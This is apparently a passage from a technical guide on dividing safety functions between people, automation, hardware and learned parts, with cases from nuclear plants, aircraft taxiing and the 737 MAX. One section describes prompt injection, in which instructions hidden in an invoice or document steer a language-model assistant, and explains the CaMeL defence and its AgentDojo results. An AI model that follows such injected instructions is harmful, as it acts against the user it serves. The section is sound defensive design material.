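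This allocation is only a hypothesis. After the designers have also proposed equipment, staffing and training, a team tests it more strictly and accepts only what it is reasonably certain will work. There are six tests:

1. Can the operator carry out the sensing, thinking and control actions that each function requires?
2. Can the operator do so under the expected physical, emotional and social conditions?
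3. Is the balance of cost between equipment and people acceptable?
4. Are the training, procedures, selection and organisation of staff adequate?
5. Will operators have enough information to stay aware of the plant's condition?
6. Is the job satisfying enough?

The team applies the tests of human performance to each function alone, then to all the functions needed together in each plant state. An operator might easily contain a leak as an isolated task, but not while also handling everything else the leak has caused. The team would then send one or more of the functions back for redesign.

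### When to prefer physics or an interlock

Pulliam and colleagues limited their procedure to choosing between people and automation in remote process control, so designers should consider hardware before they start the procedure. In the IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), the first step is to design the plant, where possible, so that natural phenomena help to keep it stable, which leaves less for people or machines to do.

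US law now requires some designers to consider hardware explicitly. Under 10 CFR 53.730(d), an applicant must state which of people, automation and the three kinds of hardware will perform the safety functions, and submit an analysis of how the plant satisfies those functions and their criteria. The rule took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It applies only to applicants who choose this licensing route.

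The rule does not rank the five options or give a method for choosing between them. According to the NRC's overview page *Part 53*, applicants also no longer have to meet the single-failure criterion, an older requirement about the loss of individual components. They rely instead on risk evaluations, several layers of protection and performance monitoring. This gives designers more freedom to combine performers, but they have to justify the combination as a whole.

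The best use of physics is to remove a hazard, because then no one has to detect or respond to it. The NRC staff's review gives the example of large water-cooled reactors, in which the nuclear reaction slows significantly as the reactor gets hotter. This property prevents a runaway reaction and gives operators time to deal with whatever caused the temperature to rise.

If the hazard remains, designers can consider a passive device or an interlock, which is a mechanism or circuit that blocks an action unless a stated condition is met. A washing machine has an interlock that keeps the door locked while the drum turns. These devices work best when one measurable condition always requires the same action. For example, a boiler should always release steam when its pressure exceeds the limit.

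Hardware is a stronger choice when the response has to be faster than a person can manage, when an accident could cut off power or communications, or when the system needs a layer of protection that does not share the software's errors. How the device fails also matters, and the IAEA recommends that systems fail safe where possible and fail gradually so that operators do not suddenly have to take over a task they have rarely practised.

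A fixed device is a poor choice when the right action depends on the circumstances. Dampers that always closed at the first sign of radiation might contain one leak, but during another they might cut off cooling air to equipment the plant needed. A solid barrier across a closed taxiway would stop aircraft without any need to detect signs, but it could damage an aircraft that hit it and would block emergency vehicles.

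Designers also have to check a simple interlock against every mode. Boiler staff, for example, have to bypass the pressure switches to test the safety valve. On the aircraft, an interlock could block the no-entry alert during take-off. If it blocked the alert only above 30 knots, the maximum taxiing speed, the alert could still sound at the start of the take-off roll. Adding the position of the thrust levers as a second condition would solve this.

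People are still part of the decision when a function is assigned to hardware. Pulliam and colleagues describe a safety feature that operators cannot fully control as, in effect, an allocation to the people who designed it or set the policy. Those people have to decide in advance what the right action will be, and the operator may be unable to correct a mistake. They should therefore choose such a device only when they are confident that its action will be right in every mode where it can operate.

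### How good the evidence is

There is little evidence that these methods make systems safer. The NRC staff's review began with 8,729 publications and narrowed them to 123. Qualitative methods were the most common, described in more than 39% of the 123. Mixed methods, such as using performance measurements to help choose fixed levels of automation, were the second most common. Nearly 25% of the publications described quantitative methods, which were not significantly newer than qualitative ones.

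The reviewers call all three kinds effective, but these percentages only show what researchers have proposed, not how accident or error rates differ between systems designed in different ways. The search also had a weakness, because the reviewers excluded the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 publications, and they name function allocation itself as an example of such a broad topic. They tried to compensate by checking reference lists, which added 44 publications.

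Records of practical use are scarce. Price and Pulliam found no system-wide allocation in the US defence projects they examined, and they blame the lack of a recognised method. But almost forty years after they and their colleagues published one, Kovesdi found very few public examples of its use. Companies may have used it without publicising it, since the NRC reviewers note that manufacturers' technical reports are often hard to obtain.

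Kovesdi also explains that the method is awkward to apply in existing plants because it suits designers who start from scratch. A plant that is upgrading its controls may have to buy a system that allows only a limited number of configurations and choose the one that divides the work best.

None of this is a reason to go back to allocating functions by habit. The IAEA's experts concluded that no method can produce a single, fully determined answer, and Pulliam and colleagues claimed only that their method would make designers consider the question in an orderly way. But a team that records its reasons for an allocation can at least find out later which of them were wrong.

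### Where a learned part breaks the procedure

The procedure works poorly for learned parts when the team decides whether automation is feasible. Pulliam and colleagues include reliability in their definition of feasibility, but their procedure has the team decide quickly, mainly on the advice of engineers who reason from experience with similar equipment. This works well enough for a thermostat, because engineers know how thermostats fail and how often.

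Engineers can also say with confidence that neural networks are able to find signs in images, and they can demonstrate one. This shows that a sign detector is possible, but says much less about whether it is reliable enough. Suppose that a network misses one sign in every hundred. The chance that it will find every sign in a demonstration with 200 independently chosen images is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13,$$

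or about one in eight. The demonstration also provides no evidence about conditions missing from the images. Experience with other networks is of limited help, because an error rate belongs to a particular network in particular conditions.

This makes it hard to place the sign detector on the decision matrix. The team may know roughly how well pilots notice signs, but until someone tests the detector, its position on the vertical axis could be almost anywhere. Its position also changes with the mode, since the same detector could be better than a pilot on a clear day and unacceptable at night.

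Price and Pulliam's early version of the method avoided this difficulty by treating a person as potentially mandatory for any function that involved detecting patterns or trends. Under that rule, a team could have assigned spotting no-entry signs to the pilot without further discussion. Machines now detect patterns well enough to make the rule obsolete, but it was also the only step in the procedure that stopped teams from assigning functions to parts whose reliability no one could establish.

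The stricter tests do not fill the gap, because five concern people and the sixth concerns cost. Pulliam and colleagues leave the automation to a separate engineering review that uses "recognized methods". Such methods existed for conventional controls, but Pai notes that the guidance for learned parts in aviation is still incomplete.

The design section of the US reactor rule in the Code of Federal Regulations sets a more suitable standard. Applicants must demonstrate that each required design feature meets its criteria, using analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. They must consider the range of conditions the feature must work in over the plant's life. The section does not mention learned parts, but it makes the applicant responsible for producing the evidence.

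A team using the 1983 procedure could adopt the same standard by recording separately whether engineers can build a learned part, whether it would fail rarely enough in each mode, and whether anyone has shown that it would. If only the first answer is yes, the team can list the sign detector as provisional, state what evidence is still needed, and leave the pilot responsible for noticing signs.

This solution is not available when the function must be automated because no person could perform it. If the learned part is unproven, the system then has no acceptable way to perform the function, even if the part did well in a demonstration. The designers have to redefine the function, find a deterministic part or a physical device that can perform it, or keep the system out of the modes that need it.

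## Checking whether people can do the work left to them

A draft allocation often gives a person part of a function, such as approving damper settings that a program has recommended or watching for signs that a detector might miss. Designers then need to state exactly what that part is and find out whether anyone could do it in the conditions where it matters.

### Dividing one function by stage and degree

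The best-known scale for describing a person's share comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It has ten levels, which Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, reprints in a report to NASA. In condensed form:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
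|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished decision | Everything up to that point |
| 2–4 | Lists the options (2), suggests one (3) or selects an action (4) | Decides, and may ignore the computer |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives notice before carrying it out | Can stop it in time |
| 7–9 | Does the whole job and reports always (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | Finds out afterwards, if at all |
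| 10 | Determines whether to do the job and whether to report it | Nothing |

Moving up one level on this scale can have a large effect. If a distracted person fails to respond, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

A single level is a poor description of a function with several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided functions into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The taxiing system, for example, could either alert the pilot or apply the brakes itself:

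| Stage | Alert only | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Camera, and the pilot looking out | The same |
| Analysing it | Sign detector and confirmation rule, and the pilot reading signs | The same |
| Deciding | Pilot | Controller, unless the pilot overrides it |
| Acting | Pilot | Controller |

Of the 123 publications in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, 112 discuss frameworks of this kind. The review summarises Parasuraman and colleagues' advice as automating perception and identification and leaving decisions to people. That advice protects less when a learned part does the perceiving. If the detector misses a sign, no alert sounds, and a pilot who relies on alerts doesn't know there is a decision to make.

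The scales also describe the machine's share of the work better than the person's. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, point out that when a low-level system only suggests actions, a person too busy to judge the suggestions may follow them as if they were commands. At a high level, people may constantly override the automation and do the job themselves. So after choosing a level for each stage, designers still have to examine the work from the person's point of view.

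### The checks

Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements for an allocation. The fifth is that designers should choose the allocation deliberately and early, before building technology that would be expensive to change. The other four are checks a team can run on a draft.

The team first checks whether each performer can do each of its functions in isolation. For people, this includes checking whether they have the authority their responsibility requires. Authority means carrying out the function, and responsibility means being accountable for the result, legally or within the organisation. When automation has the authority and a person has the responsibility, the person has to supervise. Someone who lacks the time or knowledge to supervise must decide without good grounds whether to trust the automation. If that person decides wrongly, investigators may call it human error, although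 the allocation caused it.

The next check is whether people can do all of their assigned functions at once. Average workload is a poor guide, because automation tends to reduce work in quiet periods and add to it in busy ones. For example, if an air traffic controller changes an aircraft's route, the crew may have to reprogram the autoflight system, answer the controller and find new charts within a short time. Too little work is also a problem, because people lose track of a process when they rarely have to act on it.

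Sharing a job also creates coordination work. *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, a companion paper, calls this "teamwork" and distinguishes it from "taskwork", which achieves the goals of the job. Teamwork includes programming the automation, reading its messages and waiting for it to finish. A team should add these tasks to the list and repeat the first two checks, since a person might have time for the original work but not for the coordination as well.

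Finally, the allocation has to suit the way the work unfolds. Suppose a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its speed. These functions look separate, but a change in thrust also changes the pitch, so the pilot has to keep correcting for the throttle. A static table won't show this problem, so Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, propose measures that teams can take from computer models, realistic simulators or real operations. The measures cover eight issues, including workload and mismatches between responsibility and authority.

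### Counting the monitoring tasks

Johnson's report applies these measures to an airliner descending towards Los Angeles. It compares four allocations, ranging from highly automated to mostly manual. In the highly automated one, the flight deck automation receives air traffic instructions directly. In the mostly manual one, the pilot selects each heading, speed and altitude for the autopilot. Johnson counts the functions that the automation carries out but the pilot is responsible for. The last column below shows how many tasks labelled "monitor" or "confirm" the pilot has in those functions.

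| Allocation | Automation acts, pilot answers | Monitoring tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Vertical profile, waypoints, communication with air traffic control | 6 |
| Mostly automated | Vertical profile, waypoints | 5 |
| Mixed | Waypoints | 3 |
| Mostly manual | None | 0 |

In the highly automated version, the pilot has to confirm the target altitude, target speed, active waypoint and data messages from air traffic control, and monitor progress through the waypoints and the distance to the next one. These tasks exist because the pilot is accountable for something the automation does, and none of them involves flying the aircraft.

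The count depends on Johnson's assumption that the autopilot is responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, since regulators have certified it for those tasks. The assumption is generous because the pilot still has four monitoring tasks for those functions and would have to step in if the autopilot failed. If the pilot is also responsible for those functions, the highly automated version has six mismatched functions and ten monitoring tasks.

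In Johnson's simulations, the modelled pilot dropped monitoring tasks when it reached a workload limit. This shows how an allocation can depend on checks that the pilot stops making when busiest, but it is not evidence about real pilots, because the model's rules determine which tasks it drops. More automation was better on some measures and worse on others. The automation interrupted the pilot's checklists and briefings about once per flight in the two more manual versions and about once every five flights in the two more automated ones. The more automated versions spent longer far from the planned vertical profile when permission to descend came late, but the more manual versions did when there was an unexpected tailwind.

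The same method works for the taxiing system. If it applies the brakes itself and the captain answers for the result, the captain has at least four monitoring tasks:

1. Check that the system is switched on and the camera works.
2. Check that conditions are within the operating domain.
3. Judge whether each automatic stop is justified.
4. Notice any sign that the system has missed.

The fourth task is the captain's original job. Automatic braking may still make taxiing safer by acting when the captain is distracted, but it doesn't reduce the captain's work unless someone else takes responsibility for missed signs.

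### How well people supervise automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the abilities people need for the work it leaves them. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. It also requires an up-to-date mental picture of the process and what is likely to happen next, which takes time to build if the operator has not been controlling the process. Bainbridge warned that automated systems at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

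Experiments partly support this argument. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant automating later stages or giving the automation more autonomy within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and people's results. A positive value means that the measure rose with more automation.

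| Measure | Average correlation | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is also the step from an alert to automatic braking. The result for failures is much less certain than the one for normal running, because it rests on only nine of the experiments, and their correlations ranged from 0.33, meaning that people coped better with a failure after more automation, to −1.

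Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, considered the evidence for the trade-off weak in complex work. They tested for it with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test. Findings on partially automated driving are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found levels similar to those in manual driving. A designer can't use averages from past studies to predict how much worse a trained crew will perform when automation fails. The design team has to make the automation fail without warning in a simulator and measure what its own operators do.

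### Combining people with AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were largest on tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

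The AI systems in those experiments are now obsolete, so the average is weak evidence about current ones. But the last result may matter more as AI improves. A person can improve on an AI system only by knowing when to overrule it, which is harder for someone who is worse at the task.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from an AI model. Half of the doctors received advice that had deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included checking its output.

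Some evidence also supports Bainbridge's warning about skills. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

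Engineers face the same problem if they use AI for the safety analysis itself. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models a reviewer who starts from an AI-generated list of hazards. The list shapes what the reviewer counts as a hazard, checking it leaves less time to look for others, and the reviewer doubts any hazard that the AI did not find. In the model, these effects multiply. For example, if each one left the reviewer with 80% of their ability to find missing hazards, all three would leave about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Siddique's own figures are estimates, including the 60–70% of their effort that reviewers are said to spend checking what the AI found.

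Siddique's remedy is more persuasive than the numbers. An engineer who writes a list before asking the AI what is missing avoids the framing problem and can still benefit from the AI's additions. The cockpit equivalent is a pilot who searches for signs throughout and treats the alert as an addition to that search.

### A person who catches 90% of errors

Learned parts make supervision harder because their errors can be isolated and often look like correct answers. A broken temperature controller stays broken and usually produces a trend that an operator can see. A neural network can be right thousands of times, make one error, and then be right on the next image. A false "no sign" looks exactly like a true one, so the pilot can catch it only by seeing the sign.

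Suppose a learned part makes an error in 1 of every 100 cases, and a person reviewing its output catches 90% of these errors, so 1 error in 1,000 cases gets through. Developers then improve the part until it errs once in 10,000 cases. The 90% was measured when errors were common, and the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share now that they are rare. If so, more than 1 error in 100,000 cases will get through.

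One reason is that a larger share of objections are mistaken when errors are rarer. Suppose the reviewer also objects by mistake to 1% of correct outputs. At the original error rate, 10,000 cases produce 90 justified objections and 99 mistaken ones. At the improved rate, they produce about one justified objection and 100 mistaken ones. A reviewer whose objections are wrong 99% of the time will learn to object less often, or colleagues will stop listening.

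Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, shows how large this effect could be. Assume that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. For correct outputs, these impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for wrong ones a bell curve centred on $d$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer objects when the impression exceeds a threshold $t$. If $p$ is the frequency of errors, $C_F$ the cost of a mistaken objection and $C_M$ the cost of a missed error, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

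$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right).$$

Catching 90% of errors while objecting to 1% of correct outputs corresponds to $d \approx 3.6$ and a threshold of $t \approx 2.3$. With one error in 100 cases, this threshold is the best one if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a mistaken objection. With one error in 10,000 cases and the same weighting, the best threshold rises to about 3.6, and the reviewer catches only 50% of errors. One error in 20,000 cases then gets through, five times as many as if the reviewer still caught 90%. Making the machine 100 times more reliable therefore makes the combination of machine and reviewer only 20 times more reliable. This calculation assumes the reviewer remains just as perceptive and attentive, so boredom would make the result worse.

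People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

A reviewer's catch rate can also change because the mix of errors changes. Suppose 80% of a part's errors are obvious and the reviewer catches them all, while the other 20% are plausible and the reviewer catches half. The overall catch rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, or 90%. If the developers then eliminate the obvious errors, the rate falls to 50%, although nothing about the reviewer has changed.

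A catch rate therefore belongs in a safety argument only if someone has measured it at a realistic error rate, using the kinds of errors the part makes. If the part makes one error in 10,000 cases, a reviewer would have to check about a million cases to encounter 100 errors. Planting extra errors shortens the test, but the higher error rate will probably lead the reviewer to catch a larger share of errors than they would in service.

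### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of a safety argument that relies on an untested human response. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was deterministic. Boeing added it because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

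On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, MCAS responded to another false reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement.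 In the accidents, that failure also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. The crews had to find the cause amid these simultaneous warnings, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would begin to respond within about three seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the stabiliser would have moved about 0.8 degrees after three seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

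The MCAS allocation fails the checks that Feigh and Pritchett describe. The pilots were responsible for stopping the system, but Boeing had left it out of their manual, so they did not know what they were supposed to supervise. They might have managed a runaway stabiliser on its own, but they had to deal with it alongside the other problems the faulty sensor had caused.

The assumption about pilots also led to weaker hardware protection. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that the assumed response was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. It also found that this assumption and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit had led Boeing to accept reliance on a single sensor. A more severe hazard rating would have required more protection against a sensor failure.

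When the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to both the machine's share of the work and the pilots'. The new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. Pilots also have to practise the failure in a simulator.

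## Deciding which functions a learned part may perform

Pilots and operators will miss some of a learned part's rare mistakes, so designers should be selective about the functions they give it. Six questions help them choose. The questions that take the least work to answer come first, since one answer may rule out a learned part before anyone collects data or trains a network.

### Six questions to ask about each function

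Designers first ask whether they can write the correct behaviour as rules. If they can, the part should be deterministic, so that engineers can find and fix its mistakes. For example, engineers can write a rule for sending an alert when three of the last five images contain a sign, but not for deciding whether an image contains a sign, because nobody can list all the patterns of pixels that qualify. As a practical test, two engineers can write the rule separately and compare their answers on difficult cases. If both can see the right answer but neither can explain how, the function is a candidate for learning.

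Even then, a deterministic solution may already meet the need another way. For example, a satellite position and a map might be enough to identify closed taxiways. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives two reasons for using machine learning in aircraft. Conventional engineering can't readily solve some problems, such as perception in poor visibility, and learned parts can perform some other functions more efficiently. Efficiency is the weaker reason, because the designers accept statistical failures in return for it. It is easier to defend when engineers can check the learned part against a deterministic version. Julian and colleagues (2016), for example, trained a network to replace a huge table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, which cut the memory required by a factor of about 1,000. Engineers can compare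 that network with the table entry by entry, but no such table exists for a sign detector.

Designers then consider whether a person or another part of the system could recognise a wrong output before it does harm. If so, a monitor can reject the output and a backup can take over, so the learned part doesn't have to be nearly perfect. For example, if a network controlling a boiler's burner sets the flame too high, a pressure switch will detect the excess pressure and cut off the fuel in time, whatever caused the error. But if a network that detects people near a machine misses someone, its output looks the same as when nobody is there, so a monitor can't recognise the error from the output alone.

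When nothing else will catch a learned part's errors, the part itself has to fail rarely enough, and the team has to be able to show that it does. To show with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 independent cases without an error. For less than once in a billion, they need about three billion. A team can reject some functions before building anything, because the required failure rate would take too many cases to demonstrate.

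The team also needs representative data to train and test the part. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) warns that training can overlook rare but critical conditions. This is a particular problem for safety functions, because engineers design plants to avoid the conditions in which those functions are needed. A boiler house may have years of images of a gauge reading normally and none of it above the limit. Simulated images can fill the gap only if the team can show that they resemble real ones.

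The last step is to imagine the system without the learned part. If the system would still be acceptably safe, the part is an extra layer, and the crew can switch it off whenever conditions leave its operating domain. If the system can't run without the part, the crew faces an emergency whenever they doubt that the part can handle the conditions. Designers should also consider what happens if the part stops working while people still rely on it, which can be worse than never having had it.

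### Why only sign detection is learned

The camera in the taxiing system is hardware and the pilot is a person, but designers could consider a learned part for any of the other blocks. For most of them, the answer to the question about rules is enough:

| Part | Can engineers write the rules? | Why the part is learned or deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Yes, as fixed formulas for size and brightness | Deterministic, because a network that "cleaned up" images could erase a sign |
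| Sign detector | Not for every distance, angle and light | Learned |
| Confirmation rule | Yes, by counting detections | Deterministic, because engineers can calculate how errors in single images become missed alerts |
| Controller | Yes, as "alert if the rule confirms a sign" | Deterministic, because engineers can test every combination of its few inputs |
| Flight warning system | Yes, as an order of priority for alerts | Deterministic, because existing equipment already does the job |

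The choice between a learned and a hand-written detector is closer than the table suggests. Engineers could write a program that looks for the white bar on a red background of a no-entry sign. It might work well at noon but badly when the sun is low, the paint has faded or the sign is only a few pixels wide. A team should build this version anyway. If it works well enough, the team does not need the network. Otherwise, the team can use its results to measure how much the network adds.

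Satellite positioning could make the detector redundant at an airport with good reception and an accurate map. But it can't warn about a sign that airport staff put out an hour ago, so temporary closures are the best reason to use a camera.

The answers to the remaining questions limit what the detector may do. Pilots can recognise false alerts more easily than missed signs. Before judging any network, the team has to derive the acceptable miss rate from the safety target and from how often pilots miss signs themselves. Daytime images are easier to collect than images of fog at dusk. If the detector is absent, the pilot taxis without an alert, so the alert is a reasonable use of a learned part, provided that pilots keep looking for signs.

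A network that is acceptable for triggering an alert could be unacceptable for braking the aircraft automatically. The pilot may have no time to reject a false detection before the aircraft brakes, and a crew used to automatic stops may be less ready to stop the aircraft themselves.

### A language model that proposes actions

Assistants based on language models raise the same questions when they can send messages or spend money. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses models to interpret language and ordinary code to control what happens next.

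Suppose a user asks such a system to pay the plumber's two invoices in their inbox. One language model, which sees only the request, writes a short program to find the invoices, extract the amounts and the account number, add the amounts, and pay the total. A second model reads the invoices and supplies the amounts and account number, but cannot act. An interpreter, which is deterministic software, runs the program line by line and tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against written policies. If the action would break a policy, the interpreter blocks it or refers it to the user.

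With illustrative policies for a bank account, the allocation looks like this:

| Function | Performer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Language model | Nobody can write rules for every way of phrasing it |
| Read the invoices | Language model | Layouts and wording vary too much for fixed rules |
| Add the amounts | Code | The rules of arithmetic are exact |
| Allow only approved payees and at most £1,000 a day | Code | The rule is exact, and no wording in an invoice can change it |
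| Approve exceptions | User | The user owns the money |

Current models can usually add two numbers correctly, but code does so every time and uses very little compute. The case for using code to enforce permissions is even stronger, because attackers deliberately search for inputs that the model gets wrong. A failure probability is only reliable if inputs arrive by chance, so a model that resists 99.9% of a fixed set of attacks may fail much more often against someone who keeps trying new ones.

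The code limits the harm but doesn't guarantee the right result. If the second model reads an amount of £480 as £840, the payment is still under the limit and goes to an approved payee, so no policy blocks it. The user can lose at most £1,000 a day, and only to approved payees. To catch the misreading, the designers would need another source for the amount, such as the original quotation, or a check by the user.

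On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that includes attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantees cover actions and data movement, so an attacker could still make the assistant give a false summary of an email. People also have to write and update the policies. If the policies are so strict that the system constantly asks for approval, users will start approving requests without reading them.

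Standards for learned parts often exclude language models. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) gives guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in medical equipment, but it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. Designers of such devices can still use conventional methods for the code that enforces the limits, which is another reason to put as much of the protection as possible in that code.

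### How the general standards sort the choices

Functional safety engineering deals with safety functions performed by electrical and electronic systems, and its main standard is IEC 61508. According to TR 5469, that standard recognises an order of preference for reducing risk: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 deals with AI only in the second of these, so it assumes that designers have already tried to remove the hazard.

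TR 5469 sorts uses of AI on two scales, which appear in full in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The usage level describes what the AI does. The examples in the last column are illustrative:

| Level | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A sign detector that triggers the brakes |
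| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to write the braking logic |
| B2 | Only during development, for a function that can't make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to design a status display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that affects how often aircraft pass closed taxiways |
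| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it can't affect it | A film recommender in the cabin |

The technology class describes how well engineers can establish that the AI is safe. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II requires additional methods to reduce the risk enough, and engineers can identify them. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. A single component can contain parts in different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

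Class III technology has no accepted route into Levels A1 to C. Training also has to end before the part enters service, except at Level D, where the technology may continue to learn. These limits are useful, but the scheme doesn't settle the harder cases. For Class II, the table has the same entry at every level from A1 to C, "appropriate set of requirements", so the team has to work out what is appropriate. A team also can't tell whether its network is Class II or III until it knows whether adequate methods exist, which is usually what it wants to find out.

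Even the usage level can be debatable, as it is for the no-entry alert. The detector automatically determines whether the alert sounds, which suggests A1. But Level C includes AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure isn't critical. An alert for a pilot who is already looking for signs fits that description, but no longer does if pilots come to depend on it.

TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements, which its successor, TS 22440, is intended to add. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's project listing, describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements to use alongside existing functional safety standards. These requirements cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used in development. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples and was still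 a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. Designers in December 2026 should treat TS 22440 as a draft.

### Aviation guidance and EU law

Aviation has detailed guidance for learned parts but no finished standard. EASA's guidance sorts applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 applications assist a person, Level 2 applications work with a person, and Level 3 applications are advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. The taxiing alert would probably be Level 1. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue that adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and Level 3 applications, with comments due by August 12. Separate rulemaking will create the formal requirements.

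EASA began that rulemaking with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which set out general specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, with generative AI to follow later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards such requirements by September.

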